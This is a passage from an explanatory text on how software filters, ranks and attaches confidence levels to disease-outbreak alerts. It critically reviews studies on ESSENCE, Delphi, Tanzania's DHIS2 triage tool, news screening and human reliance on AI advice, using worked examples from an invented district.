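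## Filtering and ranking alerts before staff see them

Software can reduce the number of reports staff have to read by filtering or ranking them. A filter discards reports or sorts them into groups, and staff see only the ones that pass. A ranking puts all the reports in order, usually by how unusual they are, and staff work down the list and decide where to stop.

Suppose the officer in the invented district has time to check four of her 15 alerts a week. If she picks at random, she finds about five outbreaks a year. If a ranking put 70 percent of the real alerts among each week's top four, she would find about 15 with the same number of visits. A filter that passed only those four would work equally well in an ordinary week. But if she had time for a fifth check, only the ranking would show her where to go next, because the filter would have hidden the other 11 alerts.

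Neither method needs AI, and one of the best-known attempts to rank outbreak alerts used only arithmetic.

### Ranking 35,000 alerts a week

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a national copy of ESSENCE, software that monitors emergency department visits. Coletta and Zhou (2019), in *What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?*, report that this copy produced about 35,000 alerts a week and that a local copy could produce 5,000. Practitioners often ignored the alerts. Reviewing a week's national alerts at one minute each would take nearly 15 people working full time.

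Staff at Virginia's health department had tried out ranking rules in 2008, and their results influenced a later ESSENCE function that lets users customise their alerts. Coletta and Zhou downloaded the national list, which was broken down by type of illness, county and age group, and moved an alert up the list for

- a higher count, whatever the expected count was
- a larger value of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected
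- more alerts in total for the same illness in the same county
- more earlier alerts for the same illness, county and age group
- several alerts on one day, which ranked above alerts on consecutive days, which ranked above alerts with quiet days between them
- more recent alerts.

They then reviewed the 20 highest-ranked alerts and contacted the local site about anything that seemed unusual and that neither the season nor a data problem explained. This turned up real clusters, some of which the sites already knew about. In one, health workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes meningococcal disease. In another, children had encountered a bat at summer camp and came in for preventive treatment.

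Coletta and Zhou also compared the top 5 percent of alerts with the rest.

| Average | Top 5% | Bottom 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts in the group (a total, not an average) | 1,684 | 31,265 |
| Daily count | 27 | 5 |
| Daily expected count | 17 | 3 |
| Difference between the two | 10 | 3 |
| Alerts for the same county and illness within eight days | 8 | 5 |

These differences are less informative than they look, because the ranking rules rewarded high counts and repeated alerts, so the top group was bound to have more of both. Someone would have had to investigate a sample from each group to find out whether highly ranked alerts were more often real. Coletta and Zhou reviewed 20 of about 33,000 alerts, all from the top of the ranking, and describe their results as preliminary.

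The first rule also favours big places. Suppose a city records 27 cases when 17 were expected, and a rural county records 6 when 1 was expected. The city ranks higher on the raw count, but the rural county ranks higher on the second rule, with a score of 25 against about 6. Coletta and Zhou do not explain how they combined the rules, so it is hard to know which place would have ranked higher overall, but an officer in a small county has some reason to worry about a list like this.

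### How the Delphi system works

The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University collects public health data from across the United States. Its data reviewers look for signs of outbreaks and for errors in the data, such as a sudden jump because a state has changed how it counts cases. They report what they find to health departments, forecasters and journalists. *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI system that now helps them review up to 5 million data points a day.

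The group had first tried sending an alert whenever a z-score exceeded a threshold. This produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to an earlier version of the paper, *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025). Grouping the alerts hid important ones. The reviewers gave up on alerts and went back to browsing charts, partly guided by what they had heard on the news.

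Besides the volume of alerts, reviewers had trouble interpreting quiet days. When the first few alerts were unremarkable, a reviewer could not tell whether the country was calm or someone had set the thresholds badly. She could stop reading in the first case but should distrust the system in the second.

Delphi's replacement has five parts.

The software scores each new data point by how far it departs from the expected pattern for its series. The method is unsupervised, meaning nobody trains it on labelled examples of outbreaks, so it can give a high score to something no one thought to define beforehand. Methodologists set these expectations with the reviewers and engineers and usually revise them about once a month. Unlike raw counts, scores can be compared between places and data sources.

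The second is the ranked list. A reviewer opens a row to see a map and a chart, to which she can add neighbouring counties or the whole state. She then records the event's type and severity, and whether the highlighted data point was really its source. She can also join several events into a "meta-event", as one reviewer did for repeated spikes of respiratory illness in several parts of Puerto Rico.

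The third part is a set of filters that the reviewer controls herself. She can include or exclude data by source, type or region, for example to hide a source that its provider no longer maintains.

Fourth, overview panels show where high scores are concentrated, by data source and on a county map. To colour each county, the software takes the past week's average scores for the county, its state and the nation, converts each to log₂(score + 1), and averages them over all data sources and then over the three levels. If scores run from 0 to 1, as the formula suggests, a county with the maximum score on every source gets a colour value of only one third when the rest of its state and the nation are calm. A local outbreak could therefore look pale on the map, although the county should still be near the top of the list.

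The last part is a history of the scores. Health departments revise their figures for weeks, so a point that looked extreme on Monday may look ordinary by Friday. A coloured strip under each chart shows how the average score has moved, next to a figure for how much it has varied, which warns the reviewer when a score is unstable. (Stating a probability that an alert is real is a different technique, which the next section covers.)

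### What the 54-fold gain measures

Joshi and colleagues registered their evaluation plan in advance. Over three months they added the filters, the overview panels and the score history one after another, giving each phase three to four weeks. The reviewers received no extra training.

With the new system, reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute as with the old charts, and five times as many as with a prototype that only displayed the top-ranked series. They logged up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before. They spent more time on each row as the evaluation went on, which Joshi and colleagues take as a sign that the filters and panels were leading reviewers to the right data.

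If both ratios are right, the prototype was already about 11 times as fast as the charts, so ranking alone may have produced more of the improvement than everything added later. That inference is shaky because Joshi and colleagues write that nobody used the prototype to document events for outside users, and it is unclear how they measured its rate.

The comparison is also narrower than the abstract implies. The abstract reports a 54-fold gain over "traditional alert-based methods", but the baseline was the manual dashboard that reviewers had turned to after abandoning alerts. The dashboard had been in use for 120 weeks and was a real alternative, so improving on it has some value. Improving on a usable alert list, such as one ranked by the CDC rules, would be much harder, and Delphi did not time reviewers using one.

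Some of the gain probably came from faster paperwork. One reviewer recalled spending much of the time under the old approach scrolling, sorting and documenting. The recorded events included data errors as well as public health problems, so a 54-fold gain in recording them does not mean that reviewers found 54 times as many outbreaks.

The three reviewers were also not neutral, because they belonged to the team that designed the system and met at least every two weeks for 18 months. They kept using it voluntarily, which is better evidence of trust than a compliance figure backed by a 48-hour rule. But people tend to like tools they helped build, and the reviewers already knew how this one worked. A reviewer at a state health department who had never met the developers might well stop using it after a bad first week.

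The study had no control group and its phases ran one after another, so practice or a busier respiratory illness season could explain some of the changes between phases.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on speed. Reviewers did not correct any of their records during the evaluation, whereas they made at least three corrections with the prototype. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a sign of quality, and they also found that the meta-events matched notable public health events. But errors that nobody notices also go uncorrected, and reviewers recording dozens of events in a session may have had less reason to go back. A stronger test would have had an outside epidemiologist judge a random sample of the records without seeing the scores.

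Nobody measured missed events. Joshi and colleagues believe that events the reviewers never saw were far more common than events they misjudged, but they give no count of either. Reviewers can also anchor on the ranking, a form of automation bias, and stop for the day after several uninteresting rows. Stopping early is sensible if the scores are good, but reviewers who do so would miss a measles cluster that the software placed at row 60 because it expected the wrong number of cases.

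The team could have estimated these misses by adding artificial outbreaks to copies of the data and recording how far down the list they appeared, or by asking one reviewer to search a random set of low-ranked rows each week. Both methods would have taken some of the three reviewers' limited time. The first would also have tested the health departments' original worry that an automated system would overlook places with few people.

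None of the users were frontline staff, who can seldom check an alert by opening a chart. The system could increase the work of district staff, because a central office that finds 49 events in a session has more to pass on than one that finds two. The published figures don't show how many of the extra events are worth a visit, so it is unclear whether finding more of them helps.

### Sorting community reports in Tanzania

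Tanzania's health ministry used software to deal with a backlog much closer to the front line. People can text the ministry about suspected disease in their community, and health workers can also report through an app or a web page. The messages go into DHIS2, the platform the ministry uses for its health data. Staff then have to triage each one, deciding whether it is worth verifying.

Staff could not keep up with the messages. DHIS2 (2025), in an article on the project, reports that about 15,000 arrived from 2023 to January 2024. Staff never triaged about 60 percent of those from five regions prone to cholera, anthrax and Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. When they did triage messages, it often took 36 to 48 hours.

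In mid-2024 the ministry and a laboratory at the University of Dar es Salaam built an automatic triage tool. It first looks for duplicate messages, then searches the text for disease names and symptoms from a fixed list. If a message fits a case definition, the tool marks it for a person to verify. The tool follows rules that people wrote, although DHIS2 calls it "AI-powered". The ministry hopes to add machine learning later.

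According to DHIS2, triage became almost instantaneous, the tool processed 85 percent of the backlog, and about 23 percent of reports warranted further investigation. These figures measure speed and volume, and they come from the developers, since the article draws on their conference abstract and an interview with them. The 23 percent appears to be the share of reports the rules flagged, not the share investigators confirmed. The article doesn't give the number of flagged reports that proved true or the number of real ones the tool set aside.

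Even so, the tool need not be very accurate to improve on the old system, because that system was so overloaded. If staff triaged 40 percent of messages without knowing which to read first, and made no mistakes, they caught 40 percent of the real ones. The tool processes 85 percent of messages, so it catches more than staff did if its rules recognise more than about 47 percent of the real ones it processes (0.40 ÷ 0.85). A simple keyword search may well do that for a disease with a distinctive name.

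This calculation assumes that staff can verify every report the tool flags. On a backlog of 15,000, the tool would process about 12,750 reports and flag about 2,900, fewer than the roughly 6,000 that staff would have triaged by hand at the old rate. But verifying a report takes longer than triaging it. If flagged reports now wait in a second queue, instant triage may not bring anyone to the patient sooner, and the time from message to verification would be a better measure.

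The rules could also miss a text that misspells the Swahili word for cholera, or one that describes deaths after a funeral without mentioning a listed symptom. They could pass a message saying that a village is free of cholera, because it contains the word "cholera". Removing duplicates saves work, but if three families separately report the same deaths, a tool that keeps only the first message discards the evidence from the other two. It would be better to attach the later messages to the first and show the officer the total.

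Based on the figures above, the tool set aside about 9,800 reports. If one in 200 of those was a real event, it set aside about 49 real events.

### Screening the news

Language models can skim far more of the world's news than people could read. BEACON, a programme at Boston University, uses AI to search sources such as regional newspapers, radio and social media for signs of an outbreak. Trained analysts verify what it finds before sharing it with local health officials or the public. Boston 25 News (2026) reports that the analysts work in 13 countries and cover 21 languages, and that BEACON reported more than a thousand outbreaks in its first year.

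The programme's director, Nahid Bhadelia, told the station that BEACON often catches events before they reach formal channels. That is plausible given its sources, but the thousand reports do not show how often it happened. A fair test would compare the date of each BEACON report with that of the first official notice, and count the outbreaks that officials announced but BEACON missed. The station's report has no figures for either, or for how many of the AI's suggestions the analysts rejected.

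Official use of such tools is much wider. Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), the news platform that WHO built with the European Union, now serves more than 125 countries and over 30 organisations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU funds €4 million boost to WHO's pandemic intelligence system*. The Commission agreed the funding in July 2026, and part of it pays for daily analyses of health threats that will go into the platform. Many governments evidently find EIOS useful, but a district officer can infer very little from its wide use about whether the rumour she has been asked to check is likely to be true.

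The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, has gone further with language models. Its July 2026 report, *The Digital Health Perspectives*, describes software that has several models read the same EIOS documents and combines their answers, so that one model's mistake matters less. The researchers used the results to build a database linking diseases, places and dates, and to write summaries of how outbreaks developed. These tools are prototypes. The report lists limitations including hallucination (when a model produces false statements), difficulty seeing how a model reached its answer, and slowness in taking up new knowledge, all of which matter most when a disease is new.

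Some of the documents were WHO's own outbreak notices, the source for *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025). The models' accuracy on those notices can't be converted into a rate of false alerts or missed outbreaks, because the notices describe events that officials already know about, so the models did not have to decide whether a story was true. News reports are also less orderly, and a village radio item may not give a date or a number of cases.

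The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), a summary of exploratory research, concludes that AI can bring together scattered outbreak information faster than manual review. A small Japanese trial of a related task found a less certain gain. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, five reviewers extracted data from articles about mpox, sometimes with summaries from OpenAI's o3 model and sometimes from the articles alone. The tasks took 27.5 minutes on average with the model and 34.5 without it. The adjusted saving was 7.9 minutes, with a confidence interval from 17.3 minutes faster to 1.5 minutes slower, so the trial could not rule out that the model made no difference. It covered only 20 tasks, and newer models might do better. Software is likely to save much more time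 in news screening, because screeners can reject most stories from the headline, whereas the reviewers had to extract every item properly.

Researchers can test a filter more directly by giving it reports for which they already know the right answer. *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* did this with social media posts about conjunctivitis, an eye infection. The researchers generated artificial posts describing outbreaks of known size, severity and cause, then had language models judge how likely each post was to reflect a real outbreak. They also used real posts, which matters because real people rarely write to a template. Misses are harder to count with real posts because someone first has to establish whether there was an outbreak.

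### Misses that nobody sees

In the Tanzanian system and in BEACON, people check only what the software selects. This kind of human oversight can catch false alerts, but it can't catch real ones the software left out.

Suppose the invented district installs a filter that removes 90 percent of false alerts and, by mistake, 20 percent of real ones.

| Per year | Without the filter | With the filter |
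|---|---|---|
| Real alerts that staff see | 21 | 17 |
| False alerts that staff see | 779 | 78 |
| PPV of what staff see | 2.6% | 17.6% |
| Outbreaks for which staff see no alert | 5 | 9 |

Staff would notice the drop from 15 alerts a week to about two, and they would probably trust the alerts more, with good reason. They would not notice the four extra missed outbreaks, scattered over a year among about 700 discarded alerts, so they could not learn from them.

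The filter may still be worth using. An officer with time for only four visits a week could check every alert it passes and find 17 outbreaks a year instead of about five, which outweighs the four that the filter loses.

A district with time for phone calls would do better to use the software to rank alerts instead of discarding them, and to phone about the low-ranked ones last. Phoning about all 705 discarded alerts at $2 each, then visiting the four real outbreaks and the tenth of the false alerts that a call could not rule out, would cost about $5,900. Reaching the four outbreaks a week earlier would save about $42,000 at the prices used above.

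Measuring how many real outbreaks the filter discards takes many checks. About one in 170 discarded alerts is real in this example, so if staff checked 100 at random, they would have only a 45 percent chance of finding even one. If they checked 300 and found none, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent were real, but 1 percent of a year's discards would still be seven outbreaks. Checking the alerts that narrowly failed the filter would find misses faster, provided real alerts tend to score higher than false ones. It would not catch the worst failures, which are real outbreaks with very low scores.

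Another method is to search the discarded reports for earlier signs of an outbreak once a clinic's phone call or a laboratory result has revealed it. This takes little effort, but the system must store the reports it discards, and the method can't detect outbreaks that nobody found.

People who filter reports, such as the MSF supervisors in Doolo and the commune staff in Vietnam, create the same problem. But different supervisors make different mistakes, and a herder can ask the supervisor why a report was dropped. A faulty keyword list makes the same mistake in every region, and the sender of a text may receive no answer.

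Machine learning could make such misses permanent. A triage model is trained on reports that proved real or false, and a ministry knows which were which only for reports that staff verified. If keyword rules choose which reports staff verify, the training data will omit real outbreaks that the rules discarded, and the model may learn to discard similar reports. Tanzania's ministry could reduce this risk before it adds machine learning by having staff verify a small random sample of the discarded reports, mixed in with the rest so that they get equally careful checks.

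## Showing staff how confident the system is

A ranked list shows an officer which alert to check first, but not whether any of them is worth a day's travel. A system can also state how likely each alert is to be real, using a percentage, a colour or a phrase such as "probable outbreak". This could help staff take strong alerts seriously and doubt weak ones, but only if the stated chance is accurate and staff respond to it sensibly.

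### Checking the numbers

Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match outcomes, so that about 30 percent of the alerts marked "30 percent" prove real. Evaluators check this by grouping past alerts by stated probability and comparing that probability with the share of each group that verification confirmed. Suppose the software in the invented district had attached a probability to each of last year's 800 alerts.

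| Stated chance | Alerts | Real alerts expected | Real alerts found | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620 | 6.2 | 6 | 1% |
| 5% | 140 | 7 | 7 | 5% |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 8 | 20% |

The software's predictions for the two lower groups match the outcomes. It looks overconfident about the top group, where it led staff to expect 12 outbreaks but they found eight.

Modern neural networks are poorly calibrated and often wrong when their stated confidence is high, according to evidence cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help. Developers can correct this by fitting a curve that converts a model's raw scores into the frequencies seen in past cases. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, did so for two models that detect computer attacks.

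Calibration alone does not make a display useful. Software that marked all 800 alerts "2.6 percent" would be perfectly calibrated over the year but would not help the officer choose between them.

Simple alert rules don't give the probability that an alert reflects a real outbreak. The Farrington method, for example, is meant to give a false alert in only about one outbreak-free week in 200, which is an intended specificity of 99.5 percent. The share of its alerts that reflect real outbreaks (the PPV) could still be 2 percent, so describing an alert as "99.5 percent certain" would be misleading.

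### Why the same score can mean 30 percent or 4 percent

A model can be well calibrated where its developers built it and badly wrong elsewhere, because the chance that an alert is real depends on how common outbreaks are. For example, if 1 series in 100 contains an outbreak in the place where the developers calibrated the model, a score that means a 30 percent chance there would mean a lower chance where outbreaks are rarer.

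The calculation is easiest in odds. Before anyone sees the score, the odds of an outbreak are 1 to 99, or about 0.01. A 30 percent chance means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43, so the evidence behind the score multiplies the odds by about 42. In a district where only 1 series in 1,000 holds an outbreak, the starting odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 42 gives about 0.042, or a chance of about 4 percent.

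Where outbreaks are rare, an officer would find that 96 of every 100 alerts marked "30 percent" were false, and would reasonably conclude that the software exaggerates. During an epidemic, the score would be too low. If 1 in 20 data series held an outbreak, about 69 of every 100 alerts with that score would be real. One district could go through both situations in a year.

A ministry that knows its own base rate can correct the figure with the same calculation, but most know that rate only roughly. The correction also assumes that outbreaks look the same in both places, and that harmless rises do too. That assumption would fail if, for example, clinics in the new district counted patients twice.

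### Too few outbreaks to check against

When outbreaks are rare, it is also hard to tell whether the stated probabilities are wrong. The software seemed overconfident about the top group in the table above, but that could easily be due to chance. Even if each of those 40 alerts really had a 30 percent chance of being real, eight or fewer would be real in about one year in nine.

Measuring a 30 percent rate to within five points either way takes about 320 alerts, which is eight years' worth from the district's top group. By then the diagnostic tests, the clinics and probably the software would have changed. Pooling alerts from eight similar districts would provide enough in a year, but the districts' base rates may differ, so the pooled figure could be wrong for every district even if it is right on average.

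Staff have to verify some of the alerts that look weak, just as they do with reports that a filter discards. The 620 alerts marked "1 percent" included six of the 21 outbreaks detected that year.

### Graded alarms

Instead of exact probabilities, systems can show two or more levels of likelihood, such as amber for a possible problem and red for a probable one. Sorkin and colleagues proposed these likelihood alarms in 1988, but *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) notes that their experiment had only four participants. *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) found that people given likelihood information may respond to fewer alarms overall but are more likely to respond to the true ones, with the clearest effects under high workload.

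Wiczorek and Manzey tested 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals while an automatic system inspected a container of the finished product every eight seconds. When the system raised an alert, they decided whether to "repair" the container. The system raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, and 43 percent of the alerts were real.

Half of the participants saw a red light for every alert. The other half saw red for 16 alerts, of which 88 percent were real, and amber for the remaining 52, of which 29 percent were real. Some participants in each half could also open a picture that showed whether the container was faulty.

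| Response to alerts | Plain alarm | Graded alarm, red | Graded alarm, amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, when no check was possible | 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Repaired without checking, when a check was possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked first, when a check was possible | 92% | 37% | 92% |

Participants with graded alarms trusted their system more than those with the plain alarm and did better at the ordering task. When they could check, they spent less time on red alerts, and they made no more wrong decisions.

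The benefit was different when participants could not check alerts. They could not tell real alerts from false ones of the same colour, so the number of faults they repaired can be estimated from their response rates. Of the 29 real faults that triggered alerts, participants with the plain alarm would have repaired about 20 and those with the graded alarm 18 or 19. Needless repairs would have fallen from about 27 with the plain alarm to 13 with the graded one. Wiczorek and Manzey credit graded alarms with reducing both missed faults and needless repairs, but by these estimates the graded alarm reduced only needless repairs.

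A similar experiment with 44 students supports that reading. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, found fewer needless repairs with graded alarms but no significant difference in missed faults. They also tested a version with three alert colours. The students acted on all 16 red alerts and on 12 of the 18 amber ones, half of which were real. They acted on only one of the 34 yellow alerts, although about six of those were real.

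Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students were treating yellow like the green light that meant no problem. If so, a plain alarm with a stricter threshold might work just as well. The Berlin laboratory later tested this by comparing four systems, and the stricter plain alarm led to the fewest missed faults. People acted on nearly every alarm, which more than made up for the faults the system itself missed.

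Ignoring yellow made sense in these experiments because participants lost two points for either a needless repair or a missed fault. It would make less sense with outbreaks, because missing one does far more harm than a wasted visit, and an 18 percent chance is about seven times the PPV of the invented district's alerts.

Suppose the district kept its looser threshold but showed alerts that also passed the stricter one in red and the rest in amber. If officers visited for every red alert and ignored every amber one, they would miss ten outbreaks a year, just as they would under the stricter threshold. The advantage of grading the alerts is that anyone with time could still phone about the amber ones.

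Graded alarms also affect reliance. Unlike a plain alarm with a stricter threshold, a graded alarm can keep a low first threshold, so its silence is as informative as before. But staff who treat the lowest colour as silence, as the students did with yellow, are relying on a much less reassuring signal.

### Experiments from 2020 and 2021

Most AI systems can attach a confidence score to each piece of advice, and researchers have tested whether people use it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to use facts such as age and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Participants made their own prediction, then decided whether to switch to a machine-learning model's. Some saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and these figures closely matched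 the model's actual accuracy.

When people could not see the model's confidence, they switched to its answer about equally often whether that confidence was high or low. When they could see it, they switched more often if it was above 80 percent and seemed to switch less often if it was below 60 percent, but their final accuracy did not improve. People also found the cases hard where the model was uncertain, so their own answers were no better than the model's. In the clear cases, they mostly agreed with it already.

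An officer may be better placed than these workers because she has information that the software lacks. She might know that a clinic has a new nurse who misunderstands the case definition, or that a wedding brought 200 people to a village last weekend. A low confidence figure would then prompt her to use that knowledge, which could settle the question. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to create a similar advantage by withholding marital status from the model in some conditions, but this made no significant difference.

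Explaining the advice seems to help less than one might expect. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied 1,626 people who judged book and beer reviews or answered law-school entrance questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations gave no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explaining the alternative answer too when the AI was unsure did not significantly improve the results.

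People can be persuaded by bad reasons. These findings fit the skin disease study described earlier, in which physicians who thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer usually adopted that answer.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people think before accepting advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation and sometimes how confident the AI was. The others had to decide before seeing the suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

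Taken together, these three obstacles reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice at once, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The obstacles helped people who enjoy mental effort more than they helped people who don't. A ministry could expect complaints if it made tired clinic staff type their own judgement before every alert opened, and the staff who most needed to slow down might benefit least.

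### Newer studies, including some with clinicians

Recent experiments suggest that an AI's certainty can affect how sure people feel without much affecting what they decide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain. The AI's certainty affected their confidence more than the correctness of its advice did (effect sizes of 0.12 and 0.03). In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent, a better result than Bansal and colleagues found.

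*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an explainable tool with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. The clinicians became significantly more confident in their diagnoses but not significantly more accurate, though with so few participants the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Senior clinicians did more active checking than junior ones. The paper presents the added confidence as a benefit of being able to verify the AI's predictions, but staff who are more confident and no more accurate may also be less willing to change their minds.

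Other evidence from medicine is more encouraging. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work by Tschandl and colleagues (2020) in which AI assistance improved diagnostic accuracy more when it included confidence scores. Trust cues also helped the AI-trained physicians in the trial described earlier. These studies concern individual patients, and the clinicians could examine each case on the spot.

Newer evidence also suggests that making people decide first can have a drawback. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. They had learned that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time. Seeing its answer raised their accuracy, but only to 49.8 percent, and the explanation did not raise it further. For each extra point of confidence in their first answer, their odds of adopting a conflicting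 AI answer fell by about 42 percent.

In one study, people who had already committed to an answer often dismissed good advice. Judging by its statistics, the study had only about 27 participants, and it did not compare them with people who saw the advice first. But an officer who has already typed "ordinary malaria" into a form could well become harder to persuade that the illness is something else.

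People may also respond badly to accurate numbers. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) adjusted a model's calibrated scores using prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities when they make choices, and found that people made better decisions with the adjusted scores. Such an adjustment would be hard to justify for outbreak alerts, because an officer who kept a tally would eventually find that the displayed figures did not match what she saw, and would have good reason to distrust them.

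### Security alerts and simulated analysts

Analysts who protect computer networks have a problem much like a surveillance officer's, because they receive large numbers of alerts, many of them false, and a missed attack costs far more than a wasted check. Chowdhury and Tanvir argue that a confidence figure helps such an analyst only if she also knows how high it has to be to justify action. They calculate the cut-off as

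cut-off = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

One study treats a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a cut-off of 9.1 percent. It then compares three displays using records of network traffic and two detection models.

| Display | Assumed rule for passing on an alert | Attacks missed (logistic regression / random forest) | False alarms passed on (logistic regression / random forest) |
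|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Score of at least 50% | 23,693 / 27,400 | 12,959 / 12,034 |
| Uncorrected confidence | Score of at least 70% | 32,490 / 27,509 | 9,285 / 7,681 |
| Calibrated confidence with advice | Calibrated chance of at least 9.1% | 2,286 / 77 | 20,396 / 18,007 |

No analysts took part. Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that people shown uncorrected confidence would act only when it was above 70 percent, and that people shown the advice would follow it perfectly. The table therefore shows the effect of changing a cut-off and gives no evidence about how real analysts respond to a display. The paper describes a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners as future work.

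The simulation does not fully support the paper's claims either. With the random forest, uncorrected confidence barely changed the number of missed attacks, and the total cost fell slightly. The proposed display also has a safety rule that passes on alerts just below the cut-off if the model is very uncertain. But the paper defines high uncertainty as a chance between 45 and 55 percent, far above the 9.1 percent cut-off, so the rule never applies.

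The cut-off is still useful. At the invented district's prices of $60 for a visit and $10,000 for early action, it is about 0.6 percent. Every alert marked "1 percent" in the calibration table is therefore worth a visit if the officer has time, although most people would probably take "1 percent" as a reason to ignore it.

### What a frontline worker might see

A display can present the same 3 percent chance in several ways.

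| Format | Example | Where researchers used it | Likely problem for outbreak staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "3 percent" | Buçinca and colleagues, with online participants | Looks negligible |
| Frequency | "3 in 100 past alerts like this were real" | Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, with online workers | Needs records of past outcomes |
| Colour | Amber | Wiczorek and Manzey, in a laboratory | Staff may treat the lowest colour as all clear |
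| Words | "Possible outbreak" | Wiczorek and Manzey, always together with colours | People disagree about what "possible" means |
| Reasons | "Six cases, usually two, all in one village" | Bansal and colleagues, with online participants | Can make a wrong alert more convincing |

Percentages can also mean different things in different systems. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a study of people reading X-rays, 0 percent confidence means the model gives a finding a 50 percent probability, and 100 percent confidence means certainty. On that scale, "outbreak, 30 percent confidence" would mean a 65 percent chance of an outbreak. An officer used to a system that shows plain probabilities would read it as a 30 percent chance and underrate the alert.

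A frequency is harder to misread in this way because it makes clear what is being counted. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy chose frequencies because earlier research had found that people understand them better than probabilities, but they did not compare the two. They also rounded to the nearest tenth, which would turn a 3 percent alert into "0 times out of 10". Outbreak alerts would need a scale of 100 or 1,000, and the figure should come from local alerts, as the base-rate example shows.

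Colours and words need no arithmetic, but staff have to learn what they mean. Participants in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment first practised on 60 containers and heard a sound after each mistake. The students in the later Berlin experiment practised on 100 containers, and the experimenters then told them how often each colour was right. An officer whose phone started showing amber and red without any training would have to guess what the colours meant, and might assume that a red alert is almost certainly real when only one in nine is.

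Unlike the other formats, reasons give an officer something she can check. If the reason given is that all six cases come from one village, she can phone the clinic to confirm. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations helped most when they showed where the AI might be wrong. An outbreak alert could do this by mentioning that the clinic has changed its test kits or that two of its reports were late.

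Neither the Berlin researchers nor Zhang, Liao and Bellamy compared people with stronger and weaker number skills, so their results don't show which format would suit a village volunteer with little schooling. A ministry could find out fairly cheaply by showing staff the same past alerts in different formats and asking which alerts they would check.

### Dismissal and over-reliance

Showing confidence levels can reduce both dismissal of alerts and over-reliance on them if the levels differ enough in accuracy. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, people with graded alarms acted on more of the alerts that were probably real and fewer of those that were probably false. In the income experiment, people shown the model's confidence relied on the model more when it was more likely to be right.

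Outbreak alerts are a harder case because even strong ones are usually false. If the officer in the calibration table ignored every alert marked "1 percent", she would save about $37,000 on visits, but the district would lose $60,000 by reaching six outbreaks late. The display's accurate figures would have led her to dismiss alerts worth checking.

The result is better if she has time for only four visits a week. She could then check all 180 alerts marked "5 percent" or "30 percent" and find 15 outbreaks, about as many as with the ranking described earlier. With the calibrated figures, a manager could also estimate how many outbreaks are further down the list and use that to argue for more staff.

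A confidence display on its own will probably make staff more willing to act on strong outbreak alerts and more likely to dismiss weak ones. It does little to stop staff from assuming that no alert means no outbreak, because it appears only when there is an alert. Experiments suggest that people who make their own decision before seeing the system's suggestion follow fewer wrong suggestions but may also reject more right ones.

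One way to limit the harm is to attach an action to each level, so that an alert with a 1 percent chance reads "phone the clinic today" and one with a 30 percent chance reads "visit within 48 hours". If a $2 call again ruled out nine in ten false alerts and no real ones, following up the 620 weakest alerts in the table would cost about $5,300 a year, including the remaining visits. Officers would not have to work out that a 1 percent chance is worth a call. The instruction would also make it easier for them to obey the software without thinking, so the message should still give the reason for the alert, which the officer can check during the call.

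## Feedback, training and response protocols

Staff can match their trust to a system's accuracy only if they learn how its alerts turned out. An officer who visits a village and finds three children with heat rash learns the result on the spot. If she sends blood samples to a distant laboratory or hands the case to a regional team, she learns the result only if someone tells her. Otherwise, she knows only how convincing the alert looked when it arrived. She would also need a list of the outbreaks the system missed to judge how far she can rely on the absence of an alert.

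Her own results could still mislead her, since 27 percent of officers in the invented district would find nothing in their first 50 alerts. If four officers pooled their first 50 each, the chance of finding nothing among the 200 would fall to about 0.5 percent. A monthly sheet listing each alert and its result would be enough for sharing results, provided someone collected them.

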